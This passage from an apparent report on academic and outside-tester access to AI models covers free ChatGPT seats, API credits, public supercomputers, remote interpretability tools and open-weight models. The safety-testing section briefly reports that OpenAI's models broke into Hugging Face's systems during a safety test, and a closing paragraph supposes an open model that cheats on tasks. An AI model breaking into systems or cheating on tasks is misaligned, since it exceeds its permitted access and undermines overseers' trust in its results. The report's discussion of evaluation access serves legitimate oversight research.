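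In July 2026, OpenAI launched a programme to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes it as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. The first participants could each invite four colleagues and use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) lists among the company's most advanced models at the time.

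By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, and the applicants and all their colleagues could fill 65,000 seats. It had planned 10,000 seats for the summer and chose the recipients by lottery. By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to the Chinese news report *科学家拿AI干什么* (凤凰网, 2026).

OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* then raised the target to 200,000 people and announced 50,000 new grants, which are smaller than the original ones and awarded first come, first served. Each gives the recipient and up to two colleagues ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid subscription, for up to 12 months. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics or computer science, with a relevant publication in the past three years. PhD students can join only if a recipient invites them.

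Most participants use the programme to help with their work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 participants and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research use. In an accompanying survey, 251 participants estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as productive. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the respondents were judging their own productivity with a product they had received free.

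The seats are much less useful for controlled experiments on the model, partly because OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT sooner than from the API. In January 2026, it gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT, but left them in the API. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, but will keep it in the API until April 2027. A study that began on a ChatGPT seat could therefore lose its model more than a year before the same study on the API.

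Free seats also allow too few messages for large experiments. The comparison of ten prompt-search methods priced at the start of this report took ten million calls. Three people with free seats, each sending a message every 30 seconds around the clock, would send about three million in a year, and usage limits would stop them long before that. The benefits listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* do not include API access, a fixed model version or any access to weights. OpenAI clearly expects participants to publish work done with ChatGPT's help, but the programme's terms do not address whether they may publish tests of ChatGPT itself.

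API credits suit experiments better, because a researcher can choose a dated version, send requests automatically and store every answer. OpenAI's separate Researcher Access Program gives credits to qualifying projects, according to R&D World. Anthropic has offered credits for research on AI safety, and OpenAI and Google donated them to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Google also lends researchers its TPU chips, which the Stanford group used for its comparison of optimisers. Of these schemes, only the TPU loans let researchers train a model and keep it, since credits pay for answers from a model that the developer will probably retire within two years.

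### Outside safety testers

Some organisations get access to models before release to check whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that this access was getting worse. Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

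Such limits matter most for rare failures, like the one-in-1,000 case that takes about 3,000 rollouts to find reliably. If the connection can handle 40 one-hour rollouts at a time and four testers share it equally, each completes 240 a day and needs 12 or 13 days to run 3,000. In three days, a tester completes 720 rollouts and has about an even chance of missing the failure. More money would not help, because the connection limits how many rollouts a tester can run.

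Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers face short deadlines and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. Developers can decide whether to admit testers, so "you have to stay on their good side." This gives testers a reason to soften their criticism, though the article gives no example of this. Its evidence on deadlines comes from unnamed testers, and it does not say how many there were.

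Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or evaluating it. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Testing during training would require much deeper access than most outsiders have now, and developers would have to grant it while the model was still a trade secret.

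### Public computers

Governments can reduce academics' dependence on developers by paying for computing. In 2022, the United States was planning a National AI Research Resource to give academics computing time and data. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that it should also provide access to companies' models. They expected developers to stop releasing the weights of their best models, which would prevent academics from studying the most advanced models even if they had computing time.

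One proposal is a public platform that would let researchers query models, fine-tune them and examine their inner workings without downloading them. Most researchers would get easy access to most models, but would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse. Developers might join to gain the public's trust or for payment, and the resource could create an expectation that people who trained models on its computers would share them through the platform.

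Part of their case was that querying models is cheap. They estimated that a well-known paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of model use. Giving five times that amount, $500, to each of about 19,000 American PhD students in AI would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model of the time. The argument is now weaker for research on agents. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, $500 pays for about 270 rollouts, enough for one run of a medium-sized benchmark. The argument still holds for many studies that need only short answers.

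The platform would have solved the problem of withdrawal only for models whose weights it stored. If it had passed requests on to a company's servers, the company could still have retired the model.

The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the resource in January 2024. It combined time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including credits for OpenAI's models, so it partly followed the 2022 proposal. Researchers apply with a project and receive a fixed allocation.

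European governments have focused more on building large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which includes a GPU of the H100's generation. Even if these GPUs were no faster than A100s, the whole machine could supply the 700,000 GPU-hours for the ten-method comparison in less than six days. JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, opened two months later with about 24,000 of the same chips.

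Running at 40% of their advertised speed, JUPITER's chips could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 in about 24 days, but would need more than three years to match that of GPT-6 Astra. Climate scientists, physicists and many others share the machine, so no single project gets all of it. Public computers of this size are therefore large enough for nearly all the experiments described so far, including repeated comparisons of optimisers on models with billions of parameters, but not for tests at the scale of frontier models.

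The hardware also has to suit the work. Searching for hyperparameters takes thousands of small jobs, which can run whenever a few chips are free. Training one large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips at once for weeks, which keeps other users off a shared machine. Even a researcher with a large allocation may wait a long time to train a large model.

### Looking inside a model from a distance

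Some research requires reading and changing the numbers inside a model as it runs, which no ordinary API allows. This work needs no training or large numbers of queries. For example, a researcher who wants to know which layer retrieves the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru could run the model on a question about Peru, replace one layer's output with its output from a question about Chile, and see whether the answer changes from Lima to Santiago.

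The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University and funded by the National Science Foundation, lets researchers do such experiments on large open-weight models without owning the hardware. The researcher uses a free library called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which internal values to record or replace. The library sends the instructions to the Fabric's server, which carries them out on a copy of the model and returns the requested values. Many researchers can share one copy because their changes apply only to their own requests. The models have included Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights alone take up 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, too much for ten 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold.

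This resembles the platform Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but without the closed models. Its users still depend on the host to keep a model running. But if the host drops a model, anyone with enough hardware can load the same public weights and repeat the experiment, which is impossible with Codex or GPT-5.

### Open weights as a fixed basis

A downloaded model avoids all three problems of hosted ones. Nobody can withdraw the copy, a checksum shows whether it has changed, and the researcher can install software that gives the same output for the same input. The researcher also needs to record the software version and chip type, because Thinking Machines' remedy guarantees identical results only when those stay the same.

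The main objection to research on open-weight models, that they are too weak to teach researchers much about the frontier, is much less true than it used to be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Published studies of closed models are often further out of date than that when people read them.

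Running the largest open-weight models is expensive. DeepSeek-V4 uses only a small share of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, but different tokens need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,600 gigabytes. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs three of them. Renting three costs about $1,600 a day at $2.80 per chip per hour. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to two machines and about $1,100 a day, but compression can change the model's answers, so a replication has to use the same number of bits as the original study.

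A funded group that needs the model for a week can afford these prices, but most of the academics in the Brown survey could not, as they typically had four GPUs and no budget for renting more. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold Qwen3-235B at 8 bits, with some room for the text it is processing. For many questions about how to test, prompt or examine a model, a somewhat older model that several groups can run unchanged is a better choice than the newest one.

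Even with open weights, researchers still depend on developers in some ways, since many developers keep their training data secret. Two models with similar benchmark scores may also behave differently in other ways. A researcher who finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro cheats on a certain kind of task has good reason to look for the same behaviour in a closed model, but has to ask that model's developer for enough access to check.
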